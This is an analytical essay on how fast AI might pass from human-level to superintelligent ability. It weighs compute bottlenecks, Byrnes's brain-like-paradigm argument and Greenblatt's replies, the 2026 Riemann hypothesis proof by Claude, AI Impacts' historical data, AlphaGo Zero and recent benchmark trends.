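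Historical data can show how companies responded when prices changed. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to see how far the companies shifted towards compute. Compute and labour looked like substitutes when Whitfill and Wu counted total research compute, but like strong complements when they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of the largest models.

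The data are thin. Whitfill and Wu estimated research compute by taking the ratio of research to training compute that a news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024 and applying it to every company in every year. They warn that this could badly distort the second result, because it treats the number of large experiments as constant. Even with more data, it would be hard to separate the effects of inputs that grew together. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* says that some gains researchers attribute to better software may have been possible only because compute was growing too.

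Randomised trials avoid that problem by changing one input on purpose. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying both labour and compute, with AI labour as a cheaper substitute for human labour. A company could also run a cheaper survey, asking its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both, though the answers would again be beliefs.

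The main weakness of trials is their limited scale. A company might double a team's budget for a month, but is unlikely to multiply it by a thousand. Testing whether a discovery works in the largest models also requires enough compute to train one, which few organisations have.

In an ablation experiment, researchers remove one improvement from a model, train it again and measure how much worse it gets. These experiments are usually small, and Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that some of the most valuable improvements do little in small models. Removing one improvement at a time can also mislead, because if either of two improvements would prevent the same failure, removing just one does no damage and both look useless. An ablation also doesn't measure how much labour or compute it took to find an improvement.

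A model can combine several kinds of evidence to identify a bottleneck. Tadepalli compares two ways in which AI speeds up AI research, by learning to do more of the tasks and by getting more work out of each unit of compute, with the slower of the two setting the pace. In 80% of his simulations, which use estimates of recent progress, work per unit of compute is the slower one. This result is firmer than his forecast of whether a software intelligence explosion will happen, which comes out at about even odds. But his model leaves out compute for training and experiments, so it can't show whether one of those is the real bottleneck.

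### DeepSeek-V3 and the chip shortage

In a natural experiment, an outside event changes one input and researchers study the effects. American export controls created one by limiting the Chinese company DeepSeek's access to the best AI chips. According to Josephson, the final training run of its model DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800. Llama 3.1 405B, a leading model from Meta, took 30.84 million hours on the more powerful H100, about eleven times as many.

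DeepSeek made up much of the difference with better methods. Its model has a *mixture-of-experts* design, which divides the network into many parts and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. The model also compresses the information it keeps in memory about earlier text. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers, which is faster.

DeepSeek trained a strong model with a small fraction of the chip-hours Meta used for its own, which is good evidence that better methods can replace a lot of training compute.

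The comparison with Meta is much weaker evidence about how much the chip shortage slowed DeepSeek. The marginal test would compare DeepSeek with the same company given twice as many chips, and Meta is a poor substitute for that company. Meta had less reason to economise, and its model came out five months earlier, so DeepSeek had more time to learn from other people's work. With more chips, DeepSeek might have used the same methods to train a better model.

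The chip-hours also cover only the final training run, not the experiments DeepSeek needed to develop its methods. Josephson reports that the most important of those methods work best at large scale, so a company with very few chips might never have found out how good they were. He expects export controls to slow the discovery of major breakthroughs without stopping progress.

DeepSeek was also catching up to companies that had already shown models this capable were possible. But a rate-limiter for the whole takeoff would have to hold back the leading developers.

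## Could one insight take AI from unimpressive to superintelligent?

Byrnes thinks little will slow AI down once someone understands how the brain learns. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that people can do things AI can't, so an algorithm for doing them must exist. He also argues that this algorithm is probably simple enough for a small team to finish quickly.

Byrnes's case holds only if LLMs don't reach superintelligence. He believes they never will, but he doesn't argue for it in the essay. If he is wrong, the length of takeoff will depend on what limits LLMs, and his brain-like paradigm may never matter.

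### What the brain is evidence for

The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out random and learns from experience, and he calls this a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people with the same brain design went on to invent farming, science and rockets.

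If one algorithm can learn any job, developers don't have to solve the problems of each job separately. Economists tend to expect human engineers to adapt AI to every new industry, while many AI researchers expect AI systems to do the adapting. Byrnes expects that nobody will need to do it. A person learns to operate a new kind of robot by practising for a few hours, and Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI would do the same. That would remove most of the 10,000 small obstacles that could otherwise prolong a takeoff.

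But the genome has room for a lot of complexity. It contains about 3 billion base pairs, which at two bits each is about 750 megabytes. Only part of that describes the brain, but even a small fraction could hold dozens of separate tricks, each hard to discover.

Byrnes also expects brain-like AI to need very little compute. He thinks it could learn to found and run companies with a thousandth of the compute used to train LLMs in 2022. GPT-4, from that period, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, so a thousandth would be 2 × 10²². Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take 23 days at full speed. That roughly matches his guess that training to adult level would take a couple of weeks.

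In his view, getting from human level to superintelligence would then be easy. Developers could make the network bigger, run it faster, make it more curious, and create copies that share what they learn. He imagines a million sped-up copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. They wouldn't know everything, but in a day they could do what would take a person months or years of study in a new subject, and surpass the experts.

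None of these steps requires AI to improve itself, because human researchers can enlarge a network or copy it. Yudkowsky's version of a fast takeoff relied heavily on AI becoming good at AI research. Byrnes thinks an AI with that skill would have acquired it through a general ability to work things out, which would make it good at everything else too. By then the important change would have happened, and self-improvement would only shorten the last part of an already short takeoff.

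### Why the first useful results would come late

Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years covers only the takeoff, not all the work of building brain-like AI. Researchers have already spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the brain, and he expects the paradigm to arrive in perhaps 5 to 25 more years.

Byrnes thinks little work would remain after the first impressive results because brain-like AI wouldn't learn by imitating people. An LLM trains on human writing, which quickly gives it much of what people know, but he sees no clear way for it to go far beyond that. A brain-like system would have to develop its understanding from scratch. His example is Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created although nobody around them used a grammatical language. An LLM trained on no grammatical text wouldn't invent grammar. He argues that if an algorithm can reach human understanding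 without copying it, there is no reason to expect it to stop at that level.

Competition from LLMs would also delay the first impressive results. A new paradigm won't attract much money or attention until it does something LLMs can't, and LLMs can do a lot.

So every improvement in LLMs raises the level of ability at which Byrnes's takeoff begins. If LLMs could do nearly all intellectual work, a brain-like system would have to be close to superintelligent before it impressed anyone, and its takeoff would be short almost by definition. But the world would already have had years of powerful, widely used AI, which is much of what people mean by a smooth takeoff.

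Byrnes expects the details to come from neuroscience, which has produced 100,000 papers. But one reader, who had worked in a laboratory that models the cortex, had found the available data too poor to determine how cortical learning works. He expected brain-like systems to learn badly for a good while before they learned well. Byrnes replied that this phase is already under way. He said researchers have been building unimpressive versions for decades, and some are already making them run efficiently on existing chips.

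The papers would help most if the main idea were already clear and only details were missing. So far, they haven't been enough to choose between the competing theories of the cortex.

### What language models have done since

Byrnes's test for human-level AI is whether a system could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. In 2025 he predicted that LLMs would never manage projects like that. He also predicted that they would remain research tools, like Google or a programmer's editor, rather than become autonomous researchers comparable to people.

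The prediction about research now looks wrong. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's LLM. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the announcement in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. By Alpöge's account, Claude did work that search engines and code editors don't do. Alpöge had the idea of combining two arguments that worked in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the right version of the problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

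The proof doesn't settle whether LLMs could run a company alone, because Alpöge chose the strategy and software could check whether the proof was right, whereas a business plan has no such test. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so that an AI could solve the hardest math problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

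Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar objection after Elon Musk greeted the proof as the arrival of superintelligence. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), LeCun said that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. Other users replied that the teenagers also had 17 years of prior training, and that self-driving cars were already carrying passengers.

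Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, draws the opposite conclusion from the proof. In Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, he attributes LLMs' weaknesses in other fields to missing knowledge and context rather than a lack of raw intelligence. He expects models to automate all of AI research. If he is right, LLMs could reach superintelligence themselves, or find the brain-like paradigm before people do. Byrnes doubted in 2025 that LLMs would find it, but said it would hardly matter to him if they did, because he was interested in what would happen afterwards.

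Byrnes restated his view of LLMs in the summer of 2026, before the proof. In June he wrote that the brain is quite different from an enormous LLM, partly because it keeps learning throughout life and does not imitate in the way LLMs do. In July he published *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*. RL, or reinforcement learning, is the trial-and-error training that developers use to improve LLMs after they have learned from text. One reader took from the post that imitation teaches a model something with every word fragment, whereas reinforcement learning needs orders of magnitude more text to teach anything new, and that reinforcement learning may mostly improve a model's sense of when to use reasoning methods it already has.

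The Riemann proof is some evidence against this view but doesn't refute it. Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of a known one, and it draws on a huge amount of existing number theory, so it could be a recombination of methods people had already written down. But if recombining known methods can settle a question mathematicians couldn't answer for 167 years, it could also produce a lot of progress in AI research. If LLMs are limited but can still make discoveries like this one, the limit may not keep them from superintelligence.

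Some well-funded researchers still share Byrnes's doubts about LLMs. In July 2026, Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* described several who had left leading AI companies to look for other approaches. The article found little hard evidence that making LLMs bigger was about to stop working.

### The Riemann hypothesis as an analogy

Byrnes had himself used the Riemann hypothesis as an example in 2025, when it was still unsolved, to answer the objection that someone would already have found a much better AI paradigm if one existed. He admitted that very profitable technologies rarely turn up many years later than they could have, but he named a few that did, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a $1 million prize, but he wrote that this didn't mean the proof had to be intricate, since many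 proofs look elegant once found.

The hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every logical step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the next day, the organisation that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof. The first version was very long, but mathematicians and AI systems quickly shortened it.

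| Version | Length | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude, 20 November | 17.4 million lines of code | Everything |
| Readable version, 25 November | About 300,000 lines | Everything |
| Compact version, 25 November | About 76,000 lines | Everything |
| Michael Rubinstein's account for mathematicians | 265 pages | Incomplete |
| Olga Holtz's note, 2 December | 6 pages | Leaves out the hardest step |

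Alpöge also said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, but Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he was joking. He acknowledged that the code contained a lot of unnecessary material. Line counts depend on how AI writes proofs at least as much as on how hard the proofs are. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Claude produced about 14 million lines in eleven days while translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean.

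MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) explains that Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, starts from a weighted sum over certain primes and samples it only at fourth powers (1, 16, 81 and so on). She shows in six pages that if the sum stays below a certain limit, the Riemann hypothesis must be true, because any exception to the hypothesis would make the sum rise above the limit. She relies on the Lean proof for the hard part, which is proving that the sum does stay below the limit.

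Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, sets out the basic argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. One central idea is to construct objects that have to be divisible by very large numbers but can't be very large. Others have used AI to write out the whole proof in ordinary mathematical prose, in versions of 1,155 and 1,687 pages.

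There is also evidence that the original idea was compact. Alpöge described the new ideas in the simpler setting as simple, and suggested that they give a new proof of a famous theorem by Pierre Deligne about a related problem. Zhang (2026) wrote out that argument for mathematicians in *On an Elementary Proof of Weil II*, though he cautions that only its analytic core is elementary. AI proofs can become much shorter once people understand them. According to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, OpenAI published a 49-page proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis in October 2026, and a few weeks later a mathematician said he could summarise the argument in half a page.

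So Byrnes was right that a long search doesn't imply a complicated central idea. But the central idea wasn't enough to finish the proof, which is still tens of thousands of lines long even after being shortened twice. If intelligence is like this, researchers could understand its core and still have a lot of work left.

Alpöge and Claude worked through all that detail in just 41 days, from 6 October to 16 November. This fits better with AI labour quickly clearing thousands of obstacles than with there being hardly any obstacles. We can't tell from one theorem which is true of AI itself, and Byrnes only meant it as an illustration.

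### Would weaker versions come first?

Greenblatt doubts that a simple core means a short takeoff. In his reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, he says a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, but making them as good as they are still took many years of research. He expects brain-like AI to go through a similar period, in which incomplete versions are useful but far from superintelligent.

He also expects developers to combine the new paradigm with the old one. The brain may not learn by imitation, but developers could still train a brain-like system on the best human data, perhaps using 10²⁶ operations, about five times the compute used to train GPT-4. The system might then become useful earlier, at a lower level of ability, and takeoff would be smoother.

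Byrnes thinks imitation would hinder learning. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks him what he means. If a module in her brain made her repeat Bob's words whenever the same situation came up, she would probably learn less, because she would have an answer without understanding it. Byrnes agrees that predicting what Bob would say, as opposed to copying him, helps. He expects any system that relies on imitation to be no better than an LLM, in which case it wouldn't count as the start of takeoff.

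Greenblatt replied that it doesn't matter whether one calls this imitation or prediction, because if human data improve the system at all, they should help it progress more gradually through the human range. He added that LLMs trained on random computer code get better at all kinds of other tasks, so they are learning more than which words to repeat.

Byrnes also doubts that parts of the brain's algorithm would be much use to an LLM. He thinks the cortex is the part that matters, and that LLM developers already know about the others, such as learning from rewards. But developers would have strong reasons to try many different combinations, and Greenblatt's case against Byrnes needs only one of them to work well early enough to make a difference.

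Even a useful early version might soon be surpassed. The transformer, the design behind LLMs, came out five years before ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that most of that time went into scaling up, and that developers now have the computers to scale up a new idea much sooner. The transformer was nine years old at the time of the article, which estimates a roughly 25% chance that the next advance of that size comes within three years, if the wait follows the same pattern.

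### Twenty innovations, or one last part

The reader who suggested that the brain relies on about 20 separate innovations argued from evolution. Evolution can't plan ahead, so it keeps a change only if it helps straight away or at least does no harm. Each innovation must therefore have been useful when it appeared, so an AI with eight of the twenty should be better than one with seven. It might match an unskilled worker, or match an expert at enormous cost.

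Another reader objected that researchers who copy a finished machine don't have to follow the order in which it was developed. Engineers reached the modern steam engine through a series of cruder engines that all worked. But someone who takes a modern engine apart and copies it piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

Suppose, for example, that the brain has 20 innovations, researchers work them out in random order, and nothing impressive happens until they have a particular five. On average, the last of those five will be the 17th or 18th they work out (5 × 21 ÷ 6 = 17.5), leaving two or three to go. If each innovation takes six months, the whole project takes ten years, but the rest of the takeoff, once AI is impressive, lasts only about 15 months.

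The result changes if researchers can choose a better order. With only one essential innovation, the average position is 10.5, which leaves nearly five years of work after the first impressive result. Researchers might also copy a simpler brain first, since evolution has produced many working examples. But a machine with the intelligence of a rat might do nothing that interests the buyers of LLMs, because an innovation that helped an animal survive doesn't necessarily make a product.

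The same reader suggested that rats may already have all the fundamental insights. Evolution still had to supply a larger brain with blood and protect it from cancer, whereas a researcher could change one number and buy more chips to scale up an AI. If that is right, the first rat-like AI would be very close to a human-like one. The person who proposed the 20 innovations accepted that one of them might provide most of the benefit, even if all the earlier ones helped a little.

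Evolution is therefore good evidence that partial brains can work, but weaker evidence that partial copies would be impressive for years.

### Do people really learn more from each example?

People seem to need far less data than AI does. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a leading LLM trains on tens of trillions of word fragments. If the brain manages this with a much better learning algorithm, finding that algorithm could bring a large improvement all at once. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, doubts that developers have made much progress on this. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he attributes most recent gains to more and better training data.

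A post from June 2026, *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, argues that most of the difference has other causes. People start a new task with a lifetime of knowledge, while the AI in the comparison usually starts with none. In one experiment, researchers changed a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise its objects. People took more than twenty minutes to finish the changed game, compared with under two minutes for the original.

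Existing methods can also learn quickly. In *model-based reinforcement learning*, a system learns to predict how its surroundings will respond, then uses those predictions to try out actions. One such program, EfficientZero V2, averaged 2.43 times the human benchmark on classic Atari games after about two hours of play per game, though it still did badly at some games that require long exploration. Another, Dreamer 4, learned to find diamonds in Minecraft entirely from recordings, and easily beat earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data.

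These gains require more compute for each real example, because the system has to build a model of the world, imagine many possible futures and go back over old experience. The post concludes that human-like learning will probably need more total compute than today's leading models use. It therefore offers little support for the idea that one breakthrough could reduce both data and compute by orders of magnitude.

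Byrnes replied that the most important difference remains, since no known general-purpose algorithm could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds, reading and watching videos, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He thinks that if one existed, someone would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what self-driving car companies have done. The post's author agrees that some ideas are missing, but gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving experience.

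Byrnes also pointed out that people who are both deaf and blind from birth are about as intelligent as anyone else, though they miss nearly all the sensory data that other people receive. This is a good reason to doubt that abundant sensory data explains human intelligence. It doesn't count against the post's other explanations, such as the brain's size and what evolution has built into it.

Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* is one concrete proposal for a single change that would save both data and compute. Gwern suggests training extremely large networks on small, carefully chosen datasets, with much bigger adjustments at each step than developers normally make. Gwern expects such a network to perform poorly until the end of training and then settle into a more human-like way of generalising. If this works, developers could get very little warning before a large jump, much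 as Byrnes expects. The proposal would have to work on real tasks before it counted as evidence for Byrnes's view.

### Is the brain already close to the limit?

The writer Jacob Cannell has argued that the brain is near the physical limit on how much computation its energy supply allows. On this view, no redesign could produce vastly more thought with the same power, and a machine that matched the brain would need comparable resources.

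This is a serious challenge to Byrnes's gaming-chip estimate. The brain has around 150 trillion connections between its cells. If an AI needed one four-bit number for each connection, the numbers would fill 75,000 gigabytes. A gaming chip with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold less than a twentieth of 1% of that. The servers that typically run leading LLMs have eight chips and about 1,128 gigabytes of memory each, so it would take 67 of them to hold the numbers. Nobody knows whether one number per connection is a fair comparison, and Byrnes bases his estimate on the calculations he thinks the brain performs. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* also finds the chip too small, estimating that training would take at least a thousand times as much compute as the best consumer chip can supply.

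But an efficient brain doesn't rule out a superintelligent machine. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and a one-megawatt data centre has 50,000 times as much power. An AI could use energy less efficiently than a person and still think faster, remember more and run in many copies.

If brain-like AI needed a few hundred chips, or even a few thousand, a hobbyist couldn't build it at home. But the leading developers already have far more chips than that, so they could still go from first results to superintelligence quickly. Compute would hold them back for years only if brain-like AI needed more than their largest clusters could provide and researchers couldn't soon reduce the requirement.

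## How long has AI taken to pass through the range of human ability?

If something tends to slow AI down near human level, the slowdown may be visible in tasks that AI has already mastered. AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, has estimated how long computers took to go from beginner to top human level in five tasks.

| Task | First attempt to beginner | Beginner to top human level | Further progress by 2020 |
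|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 years | About 49 years (1957–2006) | 14 years |
| Draughts | About 4 years | About 38 years (1956–1994) | 13 years, ending in perfect play |
| Go | Under 19 years | Over 30 years (before 1987 to 2017) | 3 years |
| StarCraft | About 0 years | About 21 years, to high professional level | 2 years |
| Labelling photographs | Over 14 years | 3 years | 5 years |

Chess has the best data. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses Elo ratings, a scale on which a player 200 points ahead of an opponent wins about three-quarters of the time. A program from 1957 had a rating of about 800, which is beginner level. In 2006 a program called Rybka reached 2,902 and passed Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated person, at 2,851. (Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating.)

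That is a gain of about 43 points a year. By July 2020 the top program had reached 3,558, so programs gained about 47 points a year after passing Kasparov. The comparison is rough because the 1957 rating comes from an unsourced graph, but there is no sign that chess programs slowed down near human level. They took decades to go from beginner to champion because the gap in skill is so large.

This counts against the idea that human ability is a narrow band which AI will cross almost at once. *Where the falling Einstein meets the rising mouse* largely rejects that idea because of the chess and Go data, though its author used to find it convincing. AI also took decades to cross the human range in Go (Grace, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020), English draughts (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*) and StarCraft (AI Impacts, *Time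 for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, 2020).

Labelling photographs is the exception. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) found that programs spent over 14 years below the level of an untrained person, then took three years to reach that of a trained person. Perhaps training doesn't make people much better at this task.

### How often does a technology jump ahead?

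A trend that takes decades can still include sudden leaps. AI Impacts looked for them in 38 technological trends and measured each leap in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record had been rising by two units a year and suddenly rose by 200, that would count as a leap of about 100 years.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of its earlier pace. About a third of the trends had at least one such leap, and these leaps supplied 14% of all progress on average. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain leaps. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts 2015) found no leap of even ten years in either of the two AI trends, chess and image recognition. In image recognition, AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural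 networks popular, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

Some of the leaps resemble what Byrnes expects of brain-like AI. For about eighty years, ocean liners held the record for crossing the Atlantic and slowly got faster. Aeroplanes were improving more quickly, but they didn't affect the record until 1919, when one first flew the whole way, averaging about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Someone following aeroplanes could have predicted this jump, but not someone following only the Atlantic record.

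Progress also tended to speed up after a leap. Fifteen of the trends changed pace sharply, and in fourteen of them a change coincided with a leap. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material could conduct electricity without resistance had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. After researchers found a new family of materials in the 1980s, it rose by 5.7 degrees a year.

### AlphaGo Zero

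DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying any human games, is the best-known example of a machine going from nothing to superhuman play in days. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes a neural network that looks at a position, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. A search program uses these estimates to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the network to agree with the search and with the final result of the game. This improves the next search, and the cycle repeats.

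After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. After 19 hours, its play showed the fundamentals of Go. After 36 hours, it was better than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0 in a match. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and reached a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee.

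Greenblatt used the first run to estimate how much skill improves with extra compute. He measures skill in standard deviations. If skill follows a bell curve, a person two standard deviations above the median is better than about 98% of the field, and the best of several hundred thousand players is about 4.5 standard deviations above the median.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* reads the Go training curve as rising from a rating of 2,400, roughly that of the thousandth-best human player, at hour 15 to 4,000, somewhat better than the best human, at hour 40. That is a gain of about 1.9 standard deviations for a little under three times the compute, or around 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase. It estimates that the true figure for Go is between 2 and 4.

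For AI that already matches top experts, Greenblatt expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations from each tenfold increase in *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. He describes the figure as a bit above 1 with huge error bars, and bases it mainly on language models. GPT-4, for example, beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.2 on the LSAT and 1.9 on a calculus exam, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. He also assumes that each tenfold increase lets developers run three times as many copies of the AI, 1.25 times as fast, in addition to the gain in skill.

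Suppose an AI starts at the level of a skilled human, two standard deviations above the median, and ends up far superhuman, at 7.5 standard deviations above it. If each tenfold increase in compute adds *g* standard deviations, this gain of 5.5 requires 10^(5.5/*g*) times as much compute. Greenblatt estimates that AI progress at recent rates is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 15 each year, which gives the times in the last column.

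| Gain per tenfold increase (*g*) | Compute needed | Time at 15-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | About 24 times as much | 1.2 years |
| 2 | About 560 times | 2.3 years |
| 1.2 | About 38,000 times | 3.9 years |

So a threefold difference in *g* changes the compute by a factor of more than a thousand but the time by only a factor of about three. Even in the most pessimistic row, the time is less than four years, and that assumes AI does nothing to speed up its own development.

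The top row probably overstates the speed of progress, because it comes from a single training run. Developers usually choose the size of the network to suit the whole run. Someone planning a 15-hour run would have picked a different size and might have got a stronger player from the same compute. Developers also tend to make smaller adjustments to the network late in training, which brings a burst of improvement that would come earlier in a shorter run. A fair comparison needs separate runs, each designed for its own amount of compute. Greenblatt couldn't find such a comparison for AlphaGo Zero, but he notes that the larger network seems to have needed more compute to reach both 2,400 and 4,000.

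### Was the slow part finding the method?

A training curve also leaves out the research that came before it. Byrnes thinks it took a lot of work to build a system that could teach itself to play like a skilled human, and very little more to make it far better than any human. He compares LLMs to the older Go programs and his brain-like paradigm to AlphaGo.

The ratings partly support him. Google DeepMind (2017) put Crazy Stone, one of the stronger older programs, at about 1,900. AlphaGo's first published version, which beat the European champion in October 2015, was rated about 3,100, and AlphaGo Zero passed 5,000 two years later. AlphaGo Zero also ran on four of Google's AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee had used 48. Two years is the upper end of what Byrnes expects for brain-like AI.

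But those two years included several distinct improvements. Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and that merging two separate networks into one added around 600 more. A network trained to imitate human games played better than AlphaGo Zero at first, though AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day. Greenblatt expects developers to use imitation in roughly this way to get useful results early from a new paradigm.

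Greenblatt also thinks the analogy supports a different story from Byrnes's. The older Go programs were already decent players. If LLMs are like those programs, they will automate a good deal of human work before a new paradigm replaces them. The new paradigm would then take a year or two to beat the best people, and would need far more compute than a small project in a basement would have.

In chess, the new method made much less difference. DeepMind adapted AlphaGo Zero's approach to chess in 2017 and reported a rating just below 3,500. The best program on the standard list was rated 3,529 in 2019. The two ratings come from different sources, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is far less than 1,200 points. Chess programmers had spent decades improving their programs, which left less room for a leap. How far brain-like AI jumps ahead may likewise depend on how good LLMs are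 when it arrives.

### From almost nothing to almost everything in a year

LLMs have improved on some recent tests much faster than programs improved at chess. FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% when it launched in September 2026.

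AI improved even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive puzzles. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and leading models scored under 1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% for that model. In November, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified a score of 100% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, which shows how much a score can depend on the way the test is run. The best score on the standard setup was 79%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from under 1% eight months earlier.

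A benchmark score can rise quickly like this while the underlying ability improves steadily. Epoch combines benchmarks with a formula in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between a model's ability and the question's difficulty. In a simple version where all the questions are equally hard, the chance is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)). With this formula, if ability rose at a constant rate from July 2025 to September 2026, the score on FrontierMath Tier 4 at two-month intervals would be about 5%, 12%, 26%, 48%, 70%, 86%, 94% and 98%, with most of the rise in the middle of the period.

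METR's measure avoids this problem because it has no maximum. METR times people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. This *time horizon* used to double about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January 2026 update, calculates that the horizon has doubled about every three and a half months for models released since 2024, or roughly tenfold growth a year instead of threefold.

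Going from tasks that take a person one minute to ones that take a working year of 2,000 hours requires about 17 doublings. That takes almost ten years at the old rate and about five at the new one. So on this measure, too, the range of human ability looks wide.

The faster rate may not last. The post's author expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been rapidly increasing the compute they spent on reinforcement learning and couldn't keep doing so for long. One reader pointed out that the trend measured at an 80% success rate, instead of 50%, seems to have returned to its earlier slope after a burst of progress. Some METR staff suspected that measurement noise had inflated recent 50% figures.

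Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration more formally by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and checking how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: METR's time horizons, a mathematics index, and Epoch's general index of capabilities. The best explanation was the arrival of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. They brought a one-off jump, then progress two to three times as fast. On the general index, Epoch AI estimates a pace of 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

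Reasoning models are probably the closest LLMs have come to a new paradigm, and they sped up progress without taking AI straight to superintelligence. That fits the pattern AI Impacts found in older technologies.

The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model has five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers haven't trained models for such tight conditions, and adds that it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The budget may also matter, since a model spends at most a few dollars on a WeirdML problem that would cost hundreds of dollars in human labour, as the blogger joelbkr points out in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*. With more money to spend, recent models might have pulled further ahead of older ones.

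### What the tests leave out

Benchmark designers need questions whose answers they can check, and they usually use ones that somebody has already solved. Developers can train models on millions of similar questions. The three measures on which Epoch found progress accelerating mostly cover mathematics and programming, where software can mark the answers. Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

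Progress varies a lot between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that the time horizon of Tesla's self-driving software was doubling only about 0.6 times a year, or once every 20 months. METR expected time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. But it found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, so AI may still be advancing in the fields where it lags.

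In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. According to Epoch's *Our latest work*, none met the standard it expects of employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its capabilities index. These two score about the same on the index, but Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable on the real tasks. The full report, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes models that reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A system that can't tell which work is better will find it hard to improve without help, so this weakness looks more like a possible rate-limiter than anything in the chess record.

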